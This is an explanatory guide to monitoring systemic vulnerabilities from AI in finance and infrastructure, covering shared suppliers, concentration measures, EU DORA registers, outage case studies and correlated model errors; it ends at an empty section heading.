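# How to monitor systemic vulnerabilities from AI in finance, infrastructure and information systems

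## What a systemic vulnerability from AI is

A systemic vulnerability is a weakness in a system's connections or dependencies that lets one failure disrupt many institutions at once. The idea comes from finance, and regulators gave it more weight after the 2008 crisis. It applies to artificial intelligence (AI) because banks, grid operators, public agencies and news organisations buy AI services from a small group of companies and hand many of their decisions to the same few models. A fault in one company or model can therefore affect many users on the same day. The most important vulnerabilities are those in systems that support critical functions, which are services whose interruption would quickly harm many people, such as payments, electricity supply or emergency calls.

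### Shocks, vulnerabilities and systemic risk

Financial supervisors separate the event that starts a crisis from the conditions that let it spread. The event is a shock: a faulty model update, a fire in a data centre, a sudden fall in share prices. The vulnerability is already there when the shock arrives. Suppose that eight payment processors run the same AI fraud filter and that none of them can clear payments without it. Systemic risk is the chance that a wide disruption follows, together with the harm it would do. The chance has two factors:

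P(wide disruption) = P(shock) × P(spread | shock)

The second factor is the probability that trouble spreads once the shock has happened, and a vulnerability is whatever makes that factor large.

Monitoring focuses mainly on vulnerabilities because shocks are "inherently difficult to predict" (Federal Reserve, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). A supervisor who tried to forecast them would have to foresee software bugs, bankruptcies, sabotage and a supplier's decision to drop a customer. Any of these could stop the eight payment processors through the filter they share. Anyone who holds the contracts can already count the processors that depend on that filter. Although nobody can eliminate bugs, a supervisor can reduce this dependence by asking for a second supplier or a rehearsed manual procedure.

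The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across 24 countries and jurisdictions, applies this principle in its *Financial Stability Surveillance Framework* (2021), which focuses on vulnerabilities. According to XBRL International's *Financial Stability Board launches surveillance framework* (2021), the framework sorts them into those that are material now, those that may become material in two to three years, and those further off. This sorting suits AI well because dependence on it can be harmless while firms are experimenting and serious once they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

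AI can also be the source of a shock. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports on a survey that asked market contacts which shocks would do the most damage over the next 12 to 18 months. Some named AI, partly because of the high share prices of AI-related companies. A collapse in those prices would hurt even banks that had never used an AI model, so this risk requires different monitoring from shared models and suppliers.

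### Why checking firms one by one misses the problem

Suppose ten banks each lose their AI service one day in a hundred. If they use separate suppliers that fail independently, the probability that all ten are down on a given day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, and the expected wait for such a day is about twenty million times the age of the universe. If all ten use one supplier, the probability is one in a hundred, or between three and four days a year.

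| | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Days a year on which a given bank is down | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Days a year on which at least one bank is down | about 35 | 3.65 |
| Days a year on which two or more are down | about 1.6 | 3.65 |
| Probability that all ten are down on a given day | 10^-20 | 10^-2 |

An inspector who checks each bank separately will find 99% availability, with a few bad days a year, whether the banks share a supplier or use separate ones. Counting the days with an outage anywhere in the sector is misleading, because it makes the shared supplier look safer (3.65 days a year, against 35 with separate suppliers). The inspector can tell the two cases apart only by comparing outage dates across banks or by listing which supplier each bank uses.

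Most real arrangements fall between these extremes, and even a little sharing makes joint failure much more likely. Suppose the ten banks use ten different AI suppliers, but all ten suppliers rent computers from one cloud company, which fails one day in a thousand. Each bank's AI still fails one day in a hundred overall, but the chance that all ten fail on the same day is now about one in a thousand, or roughly once in three years. That is 10^17 times the chance if the failures were truly independent. The banks have no contract with the cloud company and may not know that they depend on it. A supplier's supplier, however many steps removed, is called an nth-party supplier.

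*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, argues that firms that build on the same few models acquire a shared dependency that none of them can see from its own position or remove with its own controls. Adding more firms does not help. With a hundred banks instead of ten, the joint probability would fall to 10^-200 if the banks were independent, but would stay at one in a hundred if they shared a supplier. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives a similar result for AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions with little human involvement at each step. When agents share one underlying model, the average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a fixed floor, however many agents there are.

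The ten banks illustrate a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw. In a cascade, a failure spreads from one institution to the next, as when a bank that cannot send payments leaves its counterparties short of cash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the two and warns that correlated failures do not by themselves demonstrate a cascade. Finding common-mode exposure requires knowing what institutions have in common, while finding cascades requires knowing what they owe and deliver to each other, and how fast.

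The harm from a failure depends on buffers, which are the time, spare capacity or fallback procedures that keep the failure from spreading. Losing the AI service for a day would do the ten banks little harm if it only drafts marketing letters, but would cause trouble within minutes if it approves every card payment.

### Five channels

AI can create or worsen systemic vulnerabilities through at least five channels.

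- Shared suppliers: one AI company's service goes down, and fraud screening stops at dozens of banks that morning.
- Similar behaviour: trading agents at rival funds read the same news in the same way and all sell the same bonds.
- Faster cyber-attack: attackers use AI to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack before hospitals and utilities have installed the fix.
- Model error in automated decisions: a widely used credit model misjudges one type of borrower, and every lender that relies on it turns away the same people.
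- Loss of reliable information: a fabricated report says that a bank is insolvent, and depositors withdraw their money before the bank can convince anyone otherwise.

The list overlaps with the four AI-related vulnerabilities that the Financial Stability Board (2024) identified in finance, but it also has to apply to power grids and news.

Shared suppliers are the most familiar channel. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers in many industries at once, though no AI was at fault. *SoK* (2026), a review of the most capable AI models in critical infrastructure, treats dependence on a shared model as an old kind of risk that AI enlarges, in which one compromise upstream can reach many operators at once. Similar behaviour is harder to spot because it needs no common supplier or agreement. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents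 from different firms may converge on similar strategies simply because they learned from overlapping data and use similar underlying models. Ten banks with ten different suppliers could therefore make the same mistake on the same day, and checking their contracts would not reveal that risk.

The other channels affect both shocks and vulnerabilities. Faster attacks make shocks more frequent and also shorten the time defenders have to react, which is a buffer. Bad information can start a bank run, and it can also hamper the response to one that began for other reasons, because officials and depositors have to find out what is true before they can act sensibly.

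The evidence for these claims is uneven. *SoK* describes the empirical record on failures that spread across systems as sparse. The reasoning about shared components is arithmetically sound, and outages of ordinary software support it. The claim that AI agents will stampede in a market is plausible but still mostly a prediction.

### Definitions in use

The ten banks also make a good test for the definitions of systemic risk in circulation, which differ more than their common vocabulary suggests.

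Financial definitions of systemic risk are based on what breaks. Kaufman and Scott's definition, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components", is among the most cited, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025). Under the EU regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the EU's financial system, the test is whether a disruption could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. If ten banks lost a vital service on the same day, the outage could meet either definition. Schwarcz's refinement, which came out of the 2008 crisis, is narrower because it requires an event to set off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The outage would meet it only once the affected banks began to cause losses at others.

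Under Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change this definition.

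Suppose the ten banks share a modest language model that is three years old. The model's age is irrelevant to a financial supervisor, but it nearly decides whether the risk is systemic under the AI Act. The Act's definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which a model well behind the frontier does not have. Even if the banks shared one of the most capable models of its time, it is doubtful that an ordinary outage would be a risk specific to the model's capabilities. Conversely, a new model that could help someone build a biological weapon may pose a systemic risk under the Act even if no bank or utility has ever installed it.

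Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopted the Act's definition and acknowledged that it departs from financial usage. They selected 86 of 1,781 documents and drew from them 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources. The categories are mostly kinds of harm, from damage to democracy to warfare. The sources are more useful to a monitor because several are systemic vulnerabilities under another name: "algorithmic monoculture", dependency on providers, centralised platforms and interconnected networks. But a monitor cannot use the taxonomy to decide what to watch first, because it lists the categories alphabetically and records what academics have written without judging whether it is plausible. Uuk and colleagues call it a first version based on a rapid reading of the papers. They also think that most systemic risks from AI accumulate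 gradually, more like climate change than a crash, which fits the erosion of trust in news better than the ten banks.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act captures systemic risk poorly, mainly because of the word "specific" in its definition. If the word means that a type of harm must occur only with the most advanced models, hardly anything qualifies, since older models can also support disinformation or discrimination. If it means that the level of risk must be markedly higher in advanced models, the definition excludes any risk that is the same in old and new models, however large. A third, looser reading would include any capability that advanced models have, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails in law. They add that a model can lose its systemic status when a better one appears, even though the same institutions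 still use it in the same way. They also object to the required effect on the Union market, because damage to elections or to equal treatment may never show up as a market effect. They think the EU's Digital Services Act does better, because it obliges very large platforms to assess listed kinds of systemic risk regardless of how advanced their technology is.

The criticism is right for monitoring purposes but less damaging to the Act as law. The definition helps decide which model developers carry extra duties, and a legislator may reasonably limit those duties to a few large companies. Hacker and colleagues accept such limits but want the Act to state them separately from its concept of risk. The drafters did consider cascades, since a recital of the Act mentions disruptions of critical sectors and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Other EU law, notably the financial sector's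 rules on digital resilience, partly covers suppliers. But a monitor who used Article 3(65) to decide what to study would examine a handful of frontier models and miss an older model on which ten banks depend.

Hacker and colleagues offer an alternative, which assesses systemic risk by the scale of the harm, its collective nature, its possible irreversibility and the complexity of its spread. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for any of these, so discrimination, false output from chatbots and environmental damage can all qualify. They also divide systemic risk into four levels: the failure of one widely used model, the joint failure of several models, feedback between models and large platforms, and the embedding of models in institutions such as courts or banks. This division is more useful in practice because each level suggests a different place to look for data.

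### Capabilities, adoption and vulnerabilities

Monitoring systemic vulnerabilities from AI means finding out what would stop, at how many institutions, and for how long, if a particular model or supplier failed. Much of what is called vulnerability monitoring instead measures capabilities (what models can do, such as whether a new one can find and exploit software flaws) or adoption (who uses AI and for what).

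AI adoption, AI capability and systemic vulnerability can move in different directions. Suppose 90% of banks in one country use AI, mainly to draft documents, and buy it from many suppliers. In another country, 30% of banks use AI, but they all use it to approve payments and all depend on the same supplier. The second country is more vulnerable despite its lower adoption. When a bank adds a second AI supplier as a fallback, adoption rises but the vulnerability shrinks. A more capable model can also be released without changing how much any institution depends on the old one. Capability results are most directly relevant to cyberattacks, where they help show what attackers may soon be able to do.

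Authorities have so far concentrated on AI adoption, which is easier to measure. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports a survey of the Board's members, with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but few collected data on whether AI makes markets move together. The Board found specific vulnerabilities harder to monitor than AI use. It also cautioned that public data on adoption may not correspond to the vulnerabilities it is concerned about.

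### Direct and proxy, leading and lagging indicators

The Financial Stability Board distinguishes direct indicators, which try to measure a vulnerability itself, from proxy indicators, which give indirect insight into it. For example, the number of critical services that run on one AI provider is a direct indicator, while AI job postings at banks are a proxy. Either kind can be leading or lagging. A leading indicator changes before a disruption, leaving time to act, while a lagging indicator changes only after something has gone wrong.

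| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Share of critical payment services that run on one AI supplier and have no tested fallback | Number of banks that stopped together in a supplier's last outage |
| Proxy | AI job postings at banks | Number of press reports of AI failures in finance |

Lagging indicators are still useful. Comparing the dates of past outages across the ten banks would reveal the shared supplier even if every contract stayed secret. But these indicators become available only after the banks have failed together at least once, which may be too late if the failure is rare and severe.

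Proxies are easy to collect, but they become unreliable when their link to the vulnerability changes. For example, a bank that builds its own models advertises for AI engineers. If it later decides to buy all its models from an outside company, it stops advertising, so a proxy based on job advertisements falls while the bank's dependence on a supplier grows. A proxy therefore needs an occasional check against a direct measurement, even one that covers only a few institutions.

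Calling an indicator "leading" is also a claim about the future, and with AI there is little history to test it on. Economists can check whether credit growth rose before past banking crises because there have been many of them, but there is no comparable series of system-wide failures caused by AI. For now, the case for a leading indicator has to rest on how the condition it measures could lead to failure. In the example of the ten banks, the shared contract comes first and makes the joint failure possible.

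## Mapping which critical functions depend on AI and on which suppliers

A monitor needs a map that links each critical function to the AI it uses and the companies that AI depends on, to find shared suppliers before one causes a joint failure. Each institution can draw its own map in four steps, and an authority can then combine the maps. Starting from functions is better than starting from a list of AI projects. Such a list covers the AI the institution chose to build or buy, but probably omits AI that vendors added to existing products, such as a model in payment software.

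### The procedure

1. List the critical functions, and estimate how long each can stop before serious harm follows. A large bank might settle on two hours for card payments.
2. Find the AI components in each function. The staff who run card payments go through the process step by step and note every point where a model makes or shapes a decision, such as a filter that blocks suspected fraud. They then check their list against purchase records, answers from software vendors and network logs, which show whether the bank's computers send data to an AI company.
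3. Trace the suppliers of each component, from the company that sold the fraud filter down to the makers of the chips it runs on.
4. Record the fallback and the time needed to switch to it. The bank might return to its old fixed rules for spotting fraud in 30 minutes, provided that somebody still maintains them. Moving to another vendor's filter might take four months of negotiation, data transfer and testing.

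A dependence is dangerous when switching to an alternative takes longer than the function can safely stop. In this example, the bank can switch to its old rules within the two hours but can't switch to a new vendor in that time, so the old rules are its only safe fallback. The bank should time the 30-minute switch to the old rules in a rehearsal, because the people who wrote the fallback plan are likely to underestimate how long it takes.

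The search for AI components has to include IT operations, which are easy to overlook because customers don't see them. In *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech on the European Central Bank's (ECB) supervision of AI, Machado (2026) reported that more than 85% of the large banks the ECB supervises use AI in some form. He said banks are now adding it, especially generative AI (models that produce text, code or images), mainly in IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. If engineers rely on an AI assistant to diagnose faults, an outage at the assistant's supplier could delay the repair of a payment system that contains no AI.

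### Five layers of suppliers

The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report on monitoring AI divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers and finds concentration in most of them.

| Layer | What it provides | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Specialised chips for training and running models | The highest of the five |
| Computing infrastructure | Mainly cloud services | High, with a few global companies |
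| Training data | Public data, plus much that companies own or sell | Favours companies with many users, who generate more data |
| Pre-trained models | Large general models that other firms adapt | Tends to be high because development is so expensive |
| Applications | The products that people and institutions use | Varies by type of product |

Failures in these layers reach an institution at different speeds. When a cloud service goes down, the fraud filter stops within seconds. If a chip maker stops deliveries, installed chips keep working, and the bank may notice only months later, when its cloud company has no spare capacity to sell. Faulty training data may never stop the filter, but can make it wrong about the same customers at every bank that uses it. The map should therefore record how each supplier's failure would appear and how soon, as well as the supplier's name.

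One company may also supply several layers. The Board describes technology companies that sell a model together with the cloud service it runs on, sometimes on terms that discourage customers from combining either with a rival's product. A bank that counts its model supplier and cloud supplier as two separate dependencies could lose both if one company fails. Recording each supplier's parent company at every layer avoids this mistake.

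Model updates create another shared exposure. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a group of practitioners' finding that firms have limited sight of how outside models are designed, how their performance changes and when updates will arrive. Members added that vendors often make changes at short notice, which they saw as a possible source of correlated risk. A map should therefore include each model's version and who decides when it changes. If twenty banks use the same model and its developer updates it for all of them at once, any error in the update reaches all twenty, even if the service never goes down.

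According to the Bank of England's minutes of the group's June meeting, members surveyed their own professional network and found few alternative suppliers of AI models and computing, and greater reliance on software that suppliers run for their customers. Because the survey covered only that network, it is useful for deciding where to look for dependencies but a poor basis for estimating their extent.

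### Criticality, concentration and substitutability

Three properties determine how much a dependence on an AI supplier matters: criticality, concentration and substitutability. The Financial Stability Board defines an AI service as critical to a financial firm if the service's failure could significantly impair the firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. Concentration is the degree to which many users depend on a few suppliers. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply a user can replace a supplier or do without it.

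Systemic danger arises when many institutions buy a critical service from one supplier and cannot replace it in time. Any one of these conditions alone is not necessarily a systemic problem.

The Board proposes indicators for each property, for firms' relationships with suppliers in general, and for the systemic importance of the firms affected. An authority could calculate some of them from records that firms or markets already hold, but others require judgement.

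| Area | Mostly countable | Mostly a matter of judgement or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier relationships | Share of AI applications that outside companies implemented, that use pre-trained models, or that run outside the firm's premises; notifications of suppliers and incidents | Share of all bought-in software that relies on AI somewhere underneath |
| Criticality | AI services named in recovery and resolution plans or in banks' maps of their critical operations | Number of critical AI applications from outside suppliers; registers of critical AI services |
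| Concentration | Number of AI services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones; suppliers' market shares; exposure to particular countries or regions | Number of critical AI services on one supplier; dependencies further down the chain |
| Substitutability | Prices and test results of widely used models; number of competing suppliers; number of firms with vertically integrated AI systems | Cost of switching and time needed to switch |
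| Systemic importance | Total assets of each firm | Number of systemically important firms, and share of the sector's assets, whose critical operations rely on outside AI |

Authorities mostly have the indicators on the left. Many of the members the Board surveyed track relationships with AI suppliers, several calculate concentration from the suppliers firms use most, and a few ask which applications are critical. The survey found little evidence of in-depth work on substitutability. Authorities generally ask financial firms, not AI companies, for information. Fewer than half collect data every year and none does so more often, so a firm can change its model supplier and change back between two collections without the data showing it.

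Even countable indicators need careful definitions. Some firms that buy a model and then modify it report it as an outside product, while others report it as internally developed. An authority that adds up their answers will undercount dependence on outside models. It could avoid this by asking firms who trained the original model.

Criticality is harder to map because authorities tend to rely on firms' own assessments. Suppose two banks use the same fraud filter. One calls it critical because no payment clears without it, while the other calls it non-critical because its staff could go back to fixed rules, although nobody has tried this for three years. The authority will then count one critical service where it should probably count two. It would learn more by asking each bank what share of last month's payments passed through the filter, when the bank last operated without it, and for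 how long.

The easily available data on substitutability have the opposite weakness, because they are objective but don't measure how quickly a bank could switch models. Public rankings can show that a rival's model performs as well for a similar price, but for a critical function, price matters less than how long the bank would need to connect the model, rewrite its instructions, test it on past cases and get approval to use it.

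### How concentration can increase down the chain

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is close to zero when there are many tiny suppliers and 10,000 when there is only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

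Suppose twelve payment firms buy fraud filters from four vendors, each serving three firms. Three of the vendors build their filters on a model from provider A, and the fourth uses provider B. Both providers run their models in the same cloud region, a group of data centres a cloud company runs in one area.

| Layer | Shares (%) | HHI | Equivalent number of suppliers | Firms exposed to the worst single failure |
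|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application vendors | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2,500 | 4 | 3 of 12 |
| Model providers | 75, 25 | 6,250 | 1.6 | 9 of 12 |
| Cloud region | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 12 of 12 |

A fire or a software fault in one region could stop all twelve firms, even though they may have chosen different vendors to avoid this. A survey that covered only their direct vendors would miss the risk. It would produce the figure of 2,500 and wrongly imply that no failure could affect more than a quarter of the firms.

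The result also depends on how the monitor weights firms. The table weights them equally. Suppose instead that the fourth vendor's three customers handle 70% of all payments and the other nine firms share the rest equally. Weighted by payments, the index is 5,200 for vendors (70² + 3 × 10²) and 5,800 for model providers (70² + 30²). Provider B supports 70% of payments, even though it serves fewer firms than the other provider. For a critical function, weighting by service volume is usually better than counting firms.

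Missing answers are common, and the index can account for them by giving a range. If the fourth vendor refuses to name its model provider, the index for that layer, with firms weighted equally, is either 6,250 (if the provider is a different company) or 10,000 (if it is provider A). Publishing the range is more honest than leaving the vendor out, which would give an unsupported 10,000, or assuming that the unnamed provider is a separate company.

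The index does not show whether any firm has a fallback. If five of the twelve firms can return to fixed rules in time, a failure of the cloud region stops seven firms instead of twelve, but the index remains 10,000. A monitor should therefore publish, alongside the index, the number of firms that would stop, which is also easier to explain to a minister.

### The EU's register of information

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep something close to such a map: a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT) services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the register's templates, in which every supplier has a rank in the supply chain. If a bank buys a fraud filter whose vendor rents a model that runs on a cloud service, the vendor has rank 1, the model provider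 rank 2 and the cloud company rank 3.

Each subcontractor's entry also identifies the company it supplies, so a supervisor can reconstruct the chain of suppliers. Because companies appear under standard identification codes, a supervisor with the registers of a hundred banks can count how many depend on the same cloud company, including banks that have no direct contract with it. According to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*, authorities collected the registers in April and May 2025 and used them to identify the 19 suppliers they designated as critical that November.

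The annexes to the regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also cover much of the fourth step. For each function, the firm reports whether it considers the function critical or important and how many hours it allows for recovery. For each ICT service behind such a function, the firm grades the supplier on a four-point scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable". It also reports whether it has an exit plan, how hard it would be to bring the service in-house and whether it has identified an alternative supplier. Firms may answer "Assessment not performed" to the questions about criticality and alternatives. The assessment template includes the date of the last audit but not the date on which the firm last tried its exit plan, so readers can't tell from the template whether the plan works.

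AI is hard to find in the register. The annexes list 19 types of ICT service, and none is AI. A bank that rents a language model would probably file it under software-as-a-service (software run by the supplier and used online), along with its payroll and video-call software. A supervisor could search for the codes of known AI companies, but this works badly for a large cloud company that sells both storage and models. The supply-chain template also identifies companies, not models or data centres. For the twelve firms in the example, it could show a shared cloud company but not the shared region.

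AI inside ordinary software is even harder to find. When an accounting vendor adds a rented model to its product, the bank's contract and register entry may not change. The regulation requires firms to list subcontractors mainly where they underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. This limit is reasonable, since a list of every supplier's supplier would be enormous, but it makes the register's coverage of subcontractors depend on the firm's own judgement of which functions are critical. If a bank wrongly marks a function as non-critical, the register will usually omit the model provider and the cloud company behind it.

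Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, may not appear in the register at all. The regulation defines the supply chain as a sequence of contracts, and a bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract with the developer. The Financial Stability Board points out that such models still bring third-party risk. An outage at the developer could stop a rented model but not a copy on the bank's own machines. However, a hidden flaw in the model would be present in every bank's copy, and there may be no supplier with a duty to tell the banks about it.

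Staff can also create unapproved dependences, for example when a credit analyst uses a personal chatbot account to summarise loan files. The bank has no contract with the chatbot's supplier, so the register has no entry for it. Network logs and anonymous staff surveys can roughly indicate how common this is. The map needs to show whether a critical function would slow down if the chatbot became unavailable, which the analyst's manager may not know.

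Some AI reaches banks through suppliers that do not sell technology, such as a debt collector that uses AI to make its calls. The European Banking Authority's guidelines of September 2026 cover these relationships by extending the register requirement to non-ICT services, and firms may merge the new register with the existing one (Legal 500, *Beyond Outsourcing*, 2026). The guidelines did not yet have a date of application.

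A supervisor can fill many of these gaps with a short supplement to the register, limited to critical functions. It would cover the name and version of each model, who controls its updates, where it runs, any open-weight copies, and the date and result of the last fallback test. AI companies hold much of this information. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*, a joint statement by the EU's financial supervisors in July 2026 set expectations for financial firms about the risks of frontier models but created no new legal duties for AI suppliers. A bank will usually have to get this information through its contract with the supplier, and a small bank may not have much bargaining power.

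### Outages as evidence of hidden dependence

Large outages test such maps because they stop functions whose owners did not know they depended on the failed supplier. AI did not cause any of the first three outages below, but AI services rely on the same kinds of infrastructure.

CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand, and Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights days later. An airline listing what it needs to fly passengers probably wouldn't have put antivirus software first. Because recovery can take much longer than the supplier's fix, it is also worth recording how long the customer needs to recover, as well as how quickly the supplier promises a fix.

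The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on 20 October 2025 lasted about 15 hours and disrupted more than a thousand companies. It began with a fault in the system that manages network addresses for a database service in northern Virginia. Customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts, and the AI search company Perplexity went offline. Some AWS services in other parts of the world rely on the Virginia region, so the outage could affect customers who had placed their systems elsewhere. The location named in a contract may therefore not be the only one a customer depends on.

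Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both became hard to reach, so a firm that kept one as the fallback for the other could have lost both at once. Many Cloudflare customers also could not log in to the control panel they needed to route their traffic around the fault. The failure came from a change to database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that detects automated visitors. The software that read the file then crashed, so the model's judgements were not the cause.

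An AI service can also fail when its suppliers are working normally. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT, its video generator Sora and its interface for business customers were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. A new monitoring tool had overloaded the system that controls OpenAI's servers, and engineers needed that system to remove the tool. Because ChatGPT and the business interface failed together, customers could not use one as a fallback for the other.

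There is less evidence that AI outages already affect markets. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. If the outages caused these changes, some investors were relying on a chatbot for their trading, and that dependence may not appear in any register of contracts. The finding does not show that a critical function was at risk.

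Smaller failures are far more common and can serve the same purpose. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them originated with outside suppliers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two events that year, an outage of the euro area's TARGET payment and settlement services in February and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April, each produced many reports. Each firm reports separately, so one failure can appear dozens of times in these figures. A supervisor can match the times of the reports to find shared suppliers, as with the outage dates of the ten banks.

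After each outage, a monitor can compare the institutions that stopped with those the map linked to the failed supplier. If a bank stopped without such a link, a supplier is missing from the map. If a linked bank kept running, its fallback probably worked, and the monitor can record how long the switch actually took.

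## Measuring whether different AI systems fail in the same way

As well as mapping suppliers, a monitor needs to test whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. They may, because the companies train them largely on the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes build on the same earlier model. A bank that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. Correlated error is the tendency of different models to be wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A monitor can measure it by giving the models the same cases and comparing their answers, without seeing any contracts.

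### A model and its checker

Suppose a bank has two fraud models, and each is wrong on 10% of payments. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If half of each model's errors fall on the same payments, both are wrong on 5%. The correlation between their errors is

φ = (P₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and P₁₂ is the share of cases on which both are wrong. Here it is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.44.

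| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 1% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.44 |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second misses | 10% | 50% |
| Errors left in 100,000 payments | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The last two rows assume that staff correctly resolve every payment on which the models disagree. A correlation of 0.44 leaves the bank with five times as many undetected errors as independent models would.

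When there are only two possible answers, such as fraud or no fraud, two models that are both wrong must agree. When there are more than two, the models can give different wrong answers, and their disagreement will alert staff. A monitor therefore also needs to know how often the models give the same wrong answer.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even in normal conditions. The usual worry about monoculture, which comes from farming, is an unexpected shock, such as a disease that ruins every field planted with the same crop.

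In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, independently of the other firm, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. One candidate is outstanding and a great many are mediocre. Each firm's staff rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time and second another 10%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over the cases where the firm chooses first and where it chooses second.

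| | Other firm uses its own staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 42% | 39% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 49% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40% chance, compared with 42% if both had relied on their staff. They do worse because the second firm rarely corrects the first firm's mistake when both work from the same list.

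Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the result for any ranking method that meets two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either must still be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, a firm that chooses second must be better off when the firm before it ranks less accurately. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them worse off in total. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would still leave them better off.

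Later work suggests that the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can match or beat a variety of algorithms if it combines many independent estimates. Both arguments are about the average quality of decisions, but a payments supervisor is more concerned about every firm being wrong at the same time. A combined algorithm is still a single point of failure if every firm uses it.

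### Outcome homogenisation

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied monoculture from the side of the people whom the decisions affect. Outcome homogenisation is the extent to which the same individuals or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. A borrower whom one lender wrongly turns down can go to another, unless they all make the same mistake. The measure for individuals is a ratio:

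H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

The denominator is the rate at which all the systems would fail together by chance, so H is 1 when their errors are independent. H is 5 for the bank's two fraud models. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and all three wrongly reject the same 2%, H is 0.02 / 0.001, or 20.

The ratio H can mislead on its own because it can become very large when errors are rare. Two lenders that each wrongly reject 1% of applicants, always the same people, have an H of 100, but only 1% of applicants are rejected by both. Two lenders with 10% error rates and an H of 5 both wrongly reject 5% of applicants. A monitor should publish H together with the percentage of applicants wrongly rejected by both lenders.

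Bommasani and colleagues also found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike on three datasets used in fairness research. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a small final layer than when they adjusted the whole model. Two banks that adapt the same model differently may therefore fail in the same way less often than a map of their suppliers would suggest.

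### How alike the errors are

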